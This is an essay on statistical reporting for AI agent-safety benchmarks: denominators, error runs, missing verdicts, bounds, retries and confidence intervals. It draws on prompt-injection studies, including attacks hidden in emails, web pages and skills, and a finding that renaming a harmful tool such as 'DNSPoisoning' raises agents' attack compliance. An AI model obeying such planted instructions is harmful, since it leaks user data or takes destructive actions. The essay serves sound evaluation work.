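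The safe handling rate and the conditional rate do not add up to 100% because only the safe handling rate includes the 543 runs without confirmed contact in its denominator.

The counts also give unsafe rates for the two remaining denominators: 69.4% of the 6,432 scored runs, and 70.65% (4,344) of the 6,149 runs in which the agent completed its task.

Dropping the 128 error runs raises the rate by only 1.4 percentage points, from 68.0% to 69.4%. Also dropping the 543 runs without confirmed contact with the attack raises it by another 6.4 points, to about 76%. If one table reports 68% and another reports 76%, most of the difference therefore comes from the contact rule rather than from crashes.

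Errors matter more for some individual configurations. The model Qwen3.7-Plus was unsafe in 152 of 328 runs (46.34%) with each of two harnesses, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The conditional rates are 58.02% with OpenClaw and 60.80% with Claude Code. Nearly all of this gap comes from the difference in error runs, nine with OpenClaw and 22 with Claude Code.

The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. Qwen3.7-Plus with the Codex harness was unsafe in 51.22% of all runs, and MiniMax-M3 with OpenClaw in 58.23%. On the conditional rate, Qwen3.7-Plus with Codex is worse, at 63.88% compared with 61.41%. It had 58 safe runs without confirmed contact, while MiniMax-M3 with OpenClaw had 17. Which configuration is safer therefore depends on whether such runs count in a configuration's favour.

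### Attacks that the agent never meets

*MobileWorldSafety*, which drops runs in which the agent wasn't able to reach the planted content, gave six phone-operating agents the same 142 tasks. Its published counts make it possible to calculate the rate over all tasks as well:

| Agent | Attacks that worked | Tasks kept | Rate over tasks kept | Rate over all 142 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 87 | 130 | 66.9% | 61.3% |
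| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 64 | 124 | 51.6% | 45.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 58 | 118 | 49.2% | 40.8% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 57 | 120 | 47.5% | 40.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Instruct | 47 | 106 | 44.3% | 33.1% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 36 | 89 | 40.4% | 25.4% |

The agents rank in the same order either way, but the gap between first and last grows from 26.5 to 35.9 percentage points when all tasks are counted. MAI-UI-8B did not reach the planted content in 53 of the 142 tasks. Over all tasks it appears less than half as vulnerable as Gemini-3-Pro, partly because it often got lost before reaching that content. A later version that is better at using a phone will encounter more attacks, so the rate over all tasks would be a poor guide to its behavior. This is a good reason to publish a rate conditional on reaching the planted content.

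Conditioning has a serious drawback, however, because the agent's own behaviour determines which runs stay in the denominator. In an invented example, agents C and D each do 20 runs with a malicious email in the mailbox. Agent C opens the email every time and obeys it in 8 runs. Agent D often skips messages from unknown senders, so it opens the email in 10 runs and obeys it in 6.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
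|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, over all runs | 8/20 = 40% | 6/20 = 30% |
| Unsafe, over runs in which it opened the email | 8/20 = 40% | 6/10 = 60% |

A user with this mailbox is better off with Agent D. Its caution about unknown senders is a safety habit, and the conditional rate excludes the runs in which that habit worked. If Agent D had skipped the email because it couldn't scroll down the inbox, the 60% would be more informative. The evaluator therefore needs to know why the agent didn't encounter the attack. *MobileWorldSafety* tries to exclude only failures of ability, which is the right aim, but this requires judging the cause correctly in each run.

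Conditional rates also compare agents on different tasks. MAI-UI-8B's 40.4% is calculated over the 89 tasks in which it reached the attack, and Gemini-3-Pro's 66.9% over 130 tasks. If the tasks in which only Gemini-3-Pro reached the attack contained more persuasive attacks, the gap would partly reflect the difference in tasks. Comparing two agents only on tasks in which both reached the attack removes this problem but leaves a smaller sample.

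It can also be hard to prove that contact took place. *AGENTS4D* includes every unsafe run in the conditional denominator, but includes a safe run only if there is a record of contact or of an explicit defence. Missing records can therefore remove only safe runs, which raises the rate. The effect here was small. Of the 543 safe runs without confirmed contact, 489 had bypassed the place where the attack was hidden and 54 lacked the necessary records. Adding all 54 back would lower the conditional rate from 75.75% to 75.06%.

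In a small cell, the agent may never meet the attack, which leaves the conditional rate undefined (0/0). Zhou and colleagues compared hiding places while holding the task, the type of attack and the configuration fixed. The conditional rate was defined for every hiding place in only 471 of 640 comparisons, so they used the rate over all runs as their main measure.

An evaluator who mainly wants to measure resistance can avoid much of the trouble by putting the attack where the agent is bound to see it. In *AGENTS4D*, 1,052 of 1,100 runs stayed in the conditional denominator when the attack was in the user's own message, compared with 1,111 of 1,380 when it was in a web page. Web pages have the higher conditional rate, 78.3% against 76.5%, but over all runs the rates work out to about 63% for web pages and 73% for messages. The 78.3% is the right figure for how agents treat a malicious page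 they have read, and the 63% is the right one for estimating how often such a page would cause harm in work like this.

For most safety benchmarks, the rate over scheduled or scored runs should be the main result, with the conditional rate and its run count beside it. Evaluators can calculate the overall rate without interpreting why an agent stayed away from the danger, and it compares all agents on the same planned tasks.

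### Counting only finished tasks

Another conditional rate covers only the runs in which the agent completed its task. It measures how often a result that looks fine to the user came with an unsafe act, and it prevents an agent from looking safe merely because it achieved nothing.

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports this rate for 155 cases of attacks hidden in skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and files that extend an agent. The main rate covers all the cases. A second rate covers only those in which the agent earned full marks for the original task, and excludes cases with no task score.

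| Configuration | All cases | Finished tasks | Remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus-4.6 | 24/155 = 15.5% | 15/62 = 24.2% | 9/93 = 9.7% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 69/155 = 44.5% | 22/60 = 36.7% | 47/95 = 49.5% |

Restricting the rate to finished tasks raises it for Opus-4.6 and lowers it for GPT-5.4. Error filtering can only raise an unsafe rate, because it removes no unsafe runs. Keeping only finished tasks removes both safe and unsafe runs, so the rate rises if the removed runs were unsafe less often than the finished ones and falls if they were unsafe more often. The last column, obtained by subtraction, shows that Opus-4.6 was unsafe in 9.7% of the remaining cases, compared with 24.2% of the finished ones, and GPT-5.4 in 49.5%, compared with 36.7%. The gap between the configurations falls from 29 percentage points over all cases to 12.5 over finished tasks.

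The attack can also change how many tasks the agent finishes. Jin and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on a subset of 60 cases and on clean versions of the same tasks. The agent fully completed 50.0% of the clean tasks and 31.7% of the attacked ones. The tasks it could finish despite the attack may differ from the rest, so their unsafe rate can't be used to estimate the rate on all tasks. If an agent notices an attack and abandons the task, that run also drops out of the denominator, and the agent gets no credit for it.

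Counting only finished tasks also shrinks the denominator quickly. For Claude Code with MiniMax-M2.7, attacks on the agent's outputs succeeded in 10 of 27 cases, or 37%. The rate among finished tasks is 100%, but it is based on only three cases, and Jin and colleagues advise caution about it.

The rate over finished tasks is useful to someone who will check only the result of an agent's work. It shouldn't replace the rate over all runs, because a leaked password does the same damage whether or not the agent finishes its task.

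### Small errors in the count

Even when there are no unsafe runs, the denominator determines how strong a claim the result can support. Wang observed no wrongly allowed actions among 1,360 inputs, which gives a 95% interval from 0% to 0.28%. There were also no wrongly blocked actions among the 100 legitimate inputs, but that interval extends to 3.7%, so the second result is much weaker evidence of a low error rate.

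A miscounted denominator is easy to overlook when there are no failures, because the observed rate is 0% whatever the count. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested automatic checks that decide whether an agent has finished its work. The checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged versions of good work, which puts the upper end of the 95% interval for the acceptance rate at 1.8%. Wrongly including 62 cases that didn't belong would have raised the count to 271 and lowered the upper end to 1.4%, with the observed rate still at 0%.

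Even the correct count describes only the cases it includes. Bhardwaj and colleagues had used the same collection of damaged work to find and fix faults in their checks. When they froze the checks and tried new kinds of damage, the checks wrongly accepted 23.3% of the new cases.

Losing a few runs can make the cells of one table slightly inconsistent. Suppose two models each have 35 scheduled runs and seven unsafe ones, and the first loses two runs to errors while the second loses four. Both rates are 20.0% over scheduled runs, but over scored runs they are 7/33 (21.2%) and 7/31 (22.6%). If the caption says every cell has 35 runs, a careful reader can spot the error, because no whole number of runs out of 35 gives either percentage. Printing "7/33" and "7/31" in the cells avoids the problem.

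## Reporting rates when errors are not random

If the error runs would have been unsafe as often as the rest, dropping them only reduces precision. If not, the published rate is biased, and a larger evaluation with the same faults will narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias.

### When dropping error runs is harmless

Suppose an agent's true unsafe rate is *p*. A run that would have been unsafe ends in an error with probability *a*, and a run that would have been safe does so with probability *b*. The expected rate among scored runs is

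*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

Unless *p* is 0 or 1, this equals *p* only when *a* and *b* are the same. With a true rate of 30%, the results look like this:

| Unsafe runs lost | Safe runs lost | Rate among scored runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 30.0% |
| 40% | 10% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 40% | 39.1% |

Statisticians call verdicts "missing completely at random" if the chance of losing a run does not depend on the task, the agent's behaviour or the verdict the run would have received. A power cut partway through a shuffled queue of runs comes close to this.

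Verdicts are "missing at random" if the losses depend only on what the evaluator recorded for every run, such as the run's category. One category can then lose more runs than another, but within each category the lost runs would have been unsafe as often as the scored ones.

Verdicts are "missing not at random" if whether a verdict is missing is still related to what it would have been, even after the evaluator accounts for all the recorded data. A filter that blocks an agent's most harmful requests can cause this.

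The choice between the first two assumptions changes the ranking in the invented dataset. If the verdicts are missing completely at random, the pooled rates over scored runs are fair estimates, and Model B looks slightly safer (25.0% against 25.9%). If they are missing at random within categories, the evaluator should fill in each category's lost runs at that category's own rate. This adds about 1.9 unsafe runs from Model A's four errors and about 9.3 from Model B's 24, with most of Model B's in category 6. The rates become 26.6% for Model A and 27.8% for Model B, the same rates as averaging the filtered cells gives.

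The first assumption doesn't fit Model B well, because the model lost 40% of its runs in categories 1 and 6 and 10% in the others. If every category had the same chance of losing a run, losses at least this uneven would occur in only about 1% of evaluations, according to a chi-squared test (a standard check for uneven counts). No such test can rule out the third possibility, because it would need the missing verdicts.

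### Why agents lose runs unevenly

Errors can remove some kinds of runs more often than others even if faults occur at random. Suppose every step has a 0.5% chance of ending the run in an error, whatever the agent is doing. An agent that refuses and stops at step 5 loses 2.5% of its runs to errors, while one that spends 60 steps carrying out an attack loses 26%. If half the runs are of each kind and the evaluator drops every run that ends in an error, the measured unsafe rate is 43% instead of 50%.

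The bias can also go the other way. A careful agent may take 60 steps because it checks every permission, while a careless one leaks the password at step 5. The evaluator would then lose more of the safe runs, and the reported unsafe rate would be too high. The direction of the bias depends on how long safe and unsafe runs usually take, so evaluators can't assume it without checking.

Other causes depend more directly on what the agent does. A provider's filter reacts to harmful content, and a sandbox is more likely to break under destructive commands. The agent's ability also matters. *Benchmarks as Software* found that, at a fixed time budget, the weakest agents ran out of time more often than they finished with a wrong answer. An evaluator who classed timeouts as errors would therefore lose a large part of those agents' runs.

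Errors can also recur on the same tasks. UK AISI warns that a few samples may hang, force someone to kill the process, and hang again each time *Inspect* retries them, indefinitely. Sometimes a whole task drops out. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, because of infrastructure problems. The 23 missing problems are 4.6% of the set, so a model that solved 70% of the 477 would have solved between 66.8% and 71.4% of all 500.

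### What clinical trials do about missing outcomes

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. Some patients stop taking a drug, switch to another or move away, and they may be sicker than those who stay. In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers compare everyone they assigned to the drug with everyone they assigned to the control, whether or not the patients kept to the treatment. Comparing only the patients who finished would undo the benefit of random assignment, since the drug itself may have influenced who finished.

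For agents, intention-to-treat means keeping every scheduled run in its model's total, but it doesn't supply missing verdicts. A doctor can still measure the blood pressure of a patient who stopped taking the pills, but nobody knows the verdict of a run whose grader failed. An evaluator who divides unsafe runs by scheduled runs counts every missing verdict as "safe", which intention-to-treat doesn't justify.

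ICH, the international body that harmonises the rules for drug trials, published guidance on this in 2019 as an addendum called E9(R1). Researchers have to define their estimand, an exact description of the quantity they want to estimate. The definition must cover "intercurrent events", which are events after treatment begins, such as a patient's death, that affect what the outcome means or whether it exists.

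When a provider's filter stops an agent, how to count the run depends on whether the evaluation is about the whole product or the model alone. More data can't settle that, so evaluators should choose a definition. An unreadable grader verdict is ordinary missing data, because the question is clear and only the answer is missing. Evaluators should test how much the missing verdicts could change the reported rate.

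E9(R1) calls such a test a sensitivity analysis. According to ECRIN, a European network for clinical research, researchers plan it in advance, keep the estimand (the quantity being estimated) fixed, and try other plausible assumptions, for example about why data are missing. The rate over runs in which the agent encountered the attack is useful to publish, but it estimates a different quantity, so it isn't a sensitivity analysis. ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, a notice for the drug industry, says that trial reports should also give the number and timing of each intercurrent event in each treatment group. An agent benchmark could similarly list the causes of error for each model and the step at which each error occurred.

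### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski is closely associated with partial identification, a method for determining how much the data can establish with no assumption about the missing outcomes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) applies the method to labels assigned by language models, and traces the version for corrupted or misclassified outcomes to work such as Horowitz and Manski (1995).

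The calculation for error runs is short. The rate that all scheduled runs would have shown is

(rate among scored runs × share scored) + (rate among error runs × share of errors)

For Model B, this is 25% × 80%, plus an unknown rate times 20%. The unknown rate is between 0% and 100%, so the total is between 20.0% and 40.0%. Counts give the same range, from 24/120 if every error run was safe to 48/120 if every one was unsafe. The width of the range always equals the share of runs lost to errors.

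| Treatment of error runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All counted as safe | 30/120 = 25.0% | 24/120 = 20.0% |
| Dropped | 30/116 = 25.9% | 24/96 = 25.0% |
| All counted as unsafe | 34/120 = 28.3% | 48/120 = 40.0% |

The difference between the models also has bounds. If all of Model B's error runs were safe and all of Model A's were unsafe, Model B's unsafe rate would be 8.3 points below Model A's. With the opposite assignment, it would be 15.0 points above. The data alone therefore don't show which model was safer on these 120 runs.

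These bounds account for the missing verdicts but not for sampling error, so they would stay the same with unlimited runs and the same error share. A simple way to include sampling error is to compute a 95% interval at each bound and keep the outer limits. With the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, Model B's range is 13.8% (the lower limit for 24/120) to 48.9% (the upper limit for 48/120). Model A's is 18.1% to 37.0%.

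If the evaluator drops the error runs, the Wilson intervals are 18.8% to 34.5% for Model A and 17.4% to 34.5% for Model B. The two estimates look almost equally precise, although Model B lost six times as many runs to errors.

### How many lost runs would reverse the order

A tipping-point analysis finds what the missing verdicts would have to be to overturn a conclusion. If every error run counts as safe, Model B has 24 unsafe runs and Model A has 30, so Model B looks safer. The table shows how many of Model B's 24 error runs would have to be unsafe for the models to tie, and one more would make Model B the less safe of the two.

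| Model A's error runs that were unsafe | Needed from Model B for a tie | Share of Model B's error runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 6 | 25% |
| 1 of 4 | 7 | 29% |
| 2 of 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 4 of 4 | 10 | 42% |

The evaluator then has to judge whether such a share is plausible, and the categories help. In category 6, where most of the scored runs were unsafe, Model B lost eight runs to errors and Model A lost two. If all ten were unsafe and every other lost run was safe, both models would have 32 unsafe runs. One unsafe run among Model B's other 16 lost runs would then give it more unsafe runs than Model A. The claim that Model B is safer therefore depends on a favourable guess about a few runs, so an evaluator shouldn't publish it.

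The same analysis can also show which model had fewer unsafe runs. If Model B had lost only four runs, like Model A, it would have had 24 unsafe runs to Model A's 30. Even if all four lost runs were unsafe, its total would be only 28. Model B would therefore have fewer unsafe runs on these tasks whatever the missing verdicts were, though sampling error could still explain the gap.

### A published example with three treatments

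*Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* is unusual in reporting its main result under several assumptions about failed runs. The study tests whether renaming a harmful tool, without changing the attack itself, affects an attack benchmark's score. In ASB, for example, the researchers renamed "DNSPoisoning" to "DNSConfiguration". They ran each version of the benchmark, or "arm", with 36 attacker tools, five tasks per tool and three repetitions, or 540 runs per arm for each model. Because all runs with the same tool share a name, they computed the intervals by resampling whole groups of runs.

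With Claude Haiku 4.5, neutral names raised the attack success rate from 20.85% to 34.06%, counting only attacks in which the agent never refused. This is an increase of 13.21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.33 to 21.10. Some runs failed, because of provider errors or because the model wrote no usable plan. The failure rate was 4.1% with the original names and 5.9% with the neutral ones. The researchers recognised that dropping these runs could bias the comparison, so they gave three results:

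| Treatment of failed runs | Increase in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 13.21 | 6.33 to 21.10 |
| Counted as no attack | 12.04 | 5.74 to 19.07 |
| Counted as successful attacks | 13.89 | 6.85 to 21.85 |

The results are close together, partly because each way of counting failures moves both arms in the same direction. Counting failures as successful attacks raises the rate with both the original and the neutral names, so the difference between the two rates changes little. The true outcomes of the failed runs may have differed more between the arms.

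The published percentages imply 108 successful attacks and 22 failures among the 540 runs with the original names, and 173 and 32 among the 540 with neutral names. These counts reproduce all three published increases. They also allow a calculation that the study doesn't report, in which the failures count in opposite ways in the two arms:

- If the failures were successful attacks only with the original names, the increase is (173 − 130)/540, or 7.96 points.
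- If they were successful attacks only with the neutral names, it is (205 − 108)/540, or 17.96 points.

The range is 10 points wide, compared with less than 2 for the three published treatments. The increase is positive at both ends, so the main finding still holds. However, the published intervals extend 6 to 7 points below their estimates, and subtracting a similar margin from the lower end would leave it only just above zero. Confirming that would require repeating the resampling with the failures assigned in this way.

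Another arm shows how much less an evaluator can learn when many runs fail. The researchers made the task descriptions more concrete, and 22.4% of Haiku's runs failed. When failed runs are excluded, the attack success rate is 2.23 points lower than in the original version, with an interval from −11.17 to +6.65. The percentages imply 78 successful attacks and 121 failed runs. Depending on how many failed runs in each version are counted as successful attacks, the change could be anywhere from −9.6 to +16.9 points, even before accounting for sampling error. The researchers used this arm only as a diagnostic, because changing the task text also changes the test.

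GPT-5-mini had no failed runs on ASB, so its 11.67-point increase is the same however failed runs are counted. This increase is better evidence that the names matter than any reanalysis of Haiku's failed runs.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Many evaluators will find a range of 20% to 40% useless, and sampling error widens it further. They can also fairly object that the extremes are implausible. Model B's unsafe rate is 40% only if all eight lost runs in category 1 were unsafe, although none of the 12 scored runs there was, and 20% only if all eight lost runs in category 6 were safe, although all the scored runs there were unsafe.

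I think the objection is a good reason to publish more than the bounds, but not to omit the bounds. A wide range means the evaluation lost too many runs to errors to support a precise claim, and dropping those runs from the calculation doesn't change that. When few runs end in errors, the range is narrow enough to be useful, as with Model A's 3.3 points.

The evaluator can also use the width of the range to decide what to fix. With sampling error included, Model B's range is 35 points wide. Ten times as many runs with the same 20% error share would narrow it only to 25 points, while getting verdicts for all 120 original runs would narrow it to about 15. If a second grader could grade 14 of Model B's 24 error runs from their saved records, and found six unsafe and eight safe, the worst-case bounds would narrow from 20.0–40.0% to 25.0–33.3%.

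If evaluators cannot regrade the lost runs, they can state an assumption about them, for example that the unsafe rate among lost runs in each category is within 25 percentage points of the rate among scored runs. This rules out the implausible extremes and gives ranges of 25.1% to 31.1% for Model B and 25.9% to 27.4% for Model A. The ranges still overlap, so it remains unclear which model has the higher unsafe rate, but the figures are now usable for planning. Readers who find 25 points too strict or too generous can substitute another number.

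Statistical methods can also use imperfect evidence about the missing outcomes. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses language model outputs as such evidence, without requiring them to be very accurate. In a customer-service experiment with partly artificial data, this cut the average width of the bounds by about 89%. For agents, the evidence might be a model's judgement of an incomplete record. This would first need testing on runs with known verdicts, since a record that stops before the dangerous step may contain few clues about what would have followed.

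### When crashed runs can only count as unsafe

Keeping the unsafe verdicts from crashed runs while dropping the other crashed runs inflates the unsafe rate, even if the crashes are completely random. Suppose an agent does 100 runs. In each half of a run, it has a 20% chance of committing its first unsafe act if it hasn't committed one already. The true unsafe rate is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. Now suppose 40 runs crash exactly halfway, for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour. The expected results are:

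| | Unsafe | Safe | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 complete runs | 21.6 | 38.4 | 0 |
| 40 crashed runs | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| Total | 29.6 | 38.4 | 32 |

Dropping the 32 error runs gives 29.6/68, or 43.5%, which is well above the true rate of 36%. Dividing by all 100 runs gives 29.6%, which is too low because the crashed runs never reached their second half. The worst-case bounds, 29.6% to 61.6%, contain the true rate.

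Excluding all 40 crashed runs brings the rate back to 36% here, but it discards real evidence, and a cell of 20 runs may have little data to spare.

A better method estimates the risk in each half separately and uses every run for as long as it lasted. All 100 runs completed the first half, and 20 of them were unsafe by then. Of the 60 that continued, 48 were still safe, and 9.6 of those became unsafe in the second half. The risk is 20% in each half, and combining the two gives 36% again. Medical statisticians use the same idea to estimate survival when some patients leave a study early. The method requires a ledger that records how far each run got and when the unsafe act happened. It also assumes that the runs that crashed faced the same later risk as those that continued, so it doesn't help if the agent crashed the sandbox while preparing an attack.

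### Retries also select runs

Retrying a failed run until it produces a verdict gives, in expectation, the same rate for a task as dropping the errors. It therefore does not avoid the missing-data problem, even though no error runs remain.

Suppose an agent would do something unsafe in half its runs on a task, but a sandbox bug crashes 60% of those runs just before the unsafe act. On the first try, 20% of runs are unsafe, 50% are safe and 30% end in an error. Dropping the errors gives an unsafe rate of 20/70, or 28.6%. Retrying until there is a verdict also gives 28.6%, because every new try has the same chances. With up to three retries, the share of runs that end in an error falls from 30% to 0.8%. The estimate is still far below the true rate of 50%, but readers can no longer tell from the error rate that something may be wrong.

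One advantage of retries over filtering is that they preserve the planned weights. If all 24 of Model B's error runs produced a verdict on a second try, each category would again have 20 scored runs. Retries are therefore a reasonable response to temporary faults unrelated to the agent's behaviour, even if those faults affect some categories more than others.

UK AISI gives a similar warning about *Inspect*'s automatic retries. If a bug affects only certain inputs, those inputs get more attempts and possibly a higher chance of success. The institute advises evaluators to check afterwards that results for retried samples don't differ significantly from the rest. The check is worth doing, but it has little statistical power in a small cell. Suppose two of five retried runs were unsafe, compared with three of the other 15. The unsafe rate would be 40% for retried runs and 20% for the others,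 but chance alone would put at least two of the five unsafe verdicts among the retried runs 37% of the time. The check also compares only final verdicts, so it can't show how the failed attempts would have ended without the error.

A more informative approach is to treat the retried runs as errors and compute the worst-case bounds from the first tries. In this cell, the first tries gave three unsafe runs, 12 safe runs and five errors, so the bounds are 15% to 40%. After retries, the rate is 5/20, or 25%. Publishing both the bounds and the final rate shows how much the result depends on the retries.

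Evaluators can also limit what triggers a retry. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, and retried a run only if the network failed. It did not retry runs in which the agent failed the task, broke a required procedure or used up its budget of messages or tool calls, and it kept all 840 final records in the denominator.

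This is a good rule because an agent can't easily get a second try through its own behaviour. It isn't perfect, since longer conversations make more network calls, which gives them more chances to fail. Yu and colleagues say that the 840 records don't include every attempt, and that their rates don't measure how reliable the agents are on a first try.

A software fault can also justify rerunning specific cases. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that checks each of an agent's tool calls just before it runs. Ten cases from one benchmark had failed because of a software dependency, so the researchers reran them with the same settings and merged the results by case number. This brought both affected arms to 200 scored cases. A faulty dependency probably has little to do with whether an attack would have worked, and the disclosure lets readers judge that.

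### Ceilings on errors

An evaluator can also decide in advance how many errors make a result unfit to publish. Before the main runs, Li and colleagues set a limit of 5% technical failures per reported cell. They move any cell above the limit from the main table to an appendix, where they give the causes of failure. They define technical failures to include service timeouts that remain after the planned retries, sandboxes that can't recover, malformed output from the benchmark's official grader, and runs in which the defence's own checks didn't take place. They report every rate with its numerator, valid denominator, and counts of invalid runs and technical failures, which gives readers most of what they need to compute bounds.

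The ceiling limits the worst-case range for one cell to 5 points. The difference between two cells can still vary by up to 10 points if the failed runs would have had opposite outcomes in each, as in the tool-naming study, where failure rates of 4.1% and 5.9% produced a 10-point range. A 5% failure share is also large when the measured rate is low. If a defence stops every attack in 190 scored runs and another 10 runs fail, the observed attack success rate is 0%, but the true rate across all 200 runs could be as high as 5%.

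The 5% ceiling is crude for small cells. A cell with 20 scheduled runs passes with one error (exactly 5%) but fails with two (10%), and a cell with 10 runs fails with one. In the invented dataset, the ceiling would remove all six of Model B's cells and Model A's cell for category 6, leaving no results for the category in which both models behaved worst.

Removing cells can therefore be another form of selection, especially if the tasks that provoke harmful behaviour are also the ones that crash. An error ceiling works better as a signal to stop and repair the evaluation. *Inspect* has a similar setting for runs left unfinished when the process died. If more than a chosen share are unfinished, manual recovery will not close them as errors, which prevents a provider outage from being mistaken for a completed evaluation. If a cell still exceeds the ceiling after repairs, the evaluator should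 keep it in the table, mark it, and print the worst-case bounds instead of a single rate.

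## Computing an interval for one small cell

After choosing a denominator and deciding how to report the error runs, the evaluator has *n* scored runs for each cell, *k* of them unsafe. Several methods can compute a 95% confidence interval from these two numbers. They give similar intervals when the unsafe rate is in the middle of the range, but many safety cells have rates at or near 0% or 100%, where one popular method fails.

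All the methods below assume the binomial model, with one true unsafe rate *p* for the whole cell, and account only for sampling error.

### Four methods

Let *p̂* be the observed rate *k*/*n*, and let *z* be 1.96, so that 95% of a normal distribution lies within *z* standard errors of the mean.

The Wald interval is the standard textbook formula:

*p̂* ± *z* · √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

The Wald interval uses the observed rate in place of the unknown *p* when computing the standard error. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the distribution of the observed rate approaches a bell curve as *n* grows. The theorem does not guarantee the interval's coverage in a cell of 20 runs.

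The Wilson interval uses the same bell curve but keeps *p* in the standard error. It contains every value of *p* for which

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Squaring both sides and solving for *p* gives the limits:

[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* · √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

These limits always lie between 0% and 100%. Coverage is close to 95% on average, though it can be a few points lower for some values of *p*.

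The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the *p* at which a result of *k* or fewer unsafe runs would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the *p* at which *k* or more would have that probability. If the binomial model holds, coverage is at least 95% for every *p* and every *n*. Actual coverage is usually well above 95%, so the interval tends to be wider than 95% coverage requires. In a spreadsheet, the lower and upper limits are BETA.INV(0.025, *k*, *n* − *k* + 1) and BETA.INV(0.975, *k* + 1, *n* − *k*), except that the lower limit is 0% when *k* = 0 and the upper limit is 100% when *k* = *n*.

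The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each value of *p* was before the test. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%. After the test, the distribution becomes Beta(*k* + ½, *n* − *k* + ½), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. By convention, the interval extends to 0% when *k* = 0 and to 100% when *k* = *n*. Someone who accepts the prior can say that *p* lies in the interval with at least 95% probability, which the other three methods don't allow. The method doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for every *p*.

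Three cells from the invented dataset show how the methods differ:

| Method | Model A, category 1: 0/20 | Model A, category 3: 5/19 | Model B, category 6: 12/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 6.5% to 46.1% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 11.8% to 48.8% | 75.8% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 9.1% to 51.2% | 73.5% to 100% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 11.7% | 10.8% to 48.4% | 81.5% to 100% |

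For 5/19, all four intervals support about the same conclusion. For 0/20, the Wald formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/20) = 0, so the interval has no width. But 20 safe runs don't prove that the agent is never unsafe. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of eight on average still has a 7% chance of 20 safe runs in a row.

The Wilson interval avoids this because a true rate above zero has a standard error above zero. With *p̂* = 0, its condition becomes *p*² ≤ *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the largest *p* that satisfies it is

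*z*²/(*n* + *z*²) = 3.84/23.84 = 16.1%

For Clopper-Pearson, solving (1 − *p*)^20 = 0.025 gives 16.8%.

The zero-width interval also greatly reduces the Wald method's coverage. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 5% and every cell has 20 runs. About 36% of cells will have no unsafe runs, and the Wald interval will miss the true rate in all of them. Summing the binomial probabilities gives a coverage of 64% for Wald, 92.5% for Wilson and 98.4% for both Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys. Wilson falls short of 95% here because its interval for 3/20 starts at 5.2%, just above the true rate.

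### What filtering costs in a clean cell

In category 1, both models have an unsafe rate of 0%, but Model A has 20 scored runs and Model B only 12. The Wilson upper limit is 16.1% for Model A and 24.2% for Model B.

The upper limit of 24.2% accounts for the smaller sample but still relies on the eight lost runs being like the 12 scored runs. If all eight had been unsafe, the cell would be 8/20, with an upper limit of 61.3%. The evaluator can therefore report "0 unsafe in 12 scored runs, 8 lost", with an upper limit of 24% if the losses were unrelated to behaviour and 61% if nothing is known about them.

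Model B's interval of 75.8% to 100% in category 6 depends on the same assumption. If the lost runs are counted as safe, 12 of 20 runs are unsafe and the lower limit falls to 38.7%. We can't conclude that Model B is nearly always unsafe in this category without verdicts for the lost runs.

### Cells with no unsafe runs

The "rule of three" is a shortcut for clean cells: if none of *n* runs was unsafe, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. It comes from asking which rate would make a clean result only 5% likely:

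(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For 20 runs, the shortcut gives an upper limit of 15%, and solving the equation exactly gives 13.9%. These one-sided limits are lower than the two-sided Wilson and Clopper-Pearson limits because they put the whole 5% risk of error on the upper end, while a two-sided interval puts 2.5% on each end. Either kind is legitimate, but a table that uses two-sided intervals for most cells and the rule of three for the clean ones makes the clean cells look better than they would under the same standard. An evaluator who plans to make an "at most" claim should choose the one-sided limit in advance and label it.

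The table shows how many runs, all safe, an evaluator needs to put the upper limit below a given rate:

| Claim | One-sided exact | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 36 | 35 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 72 | 73 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 368 | 381 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 | 3,838 |

A cell of 20 runs can't support even the weakest of these claims.

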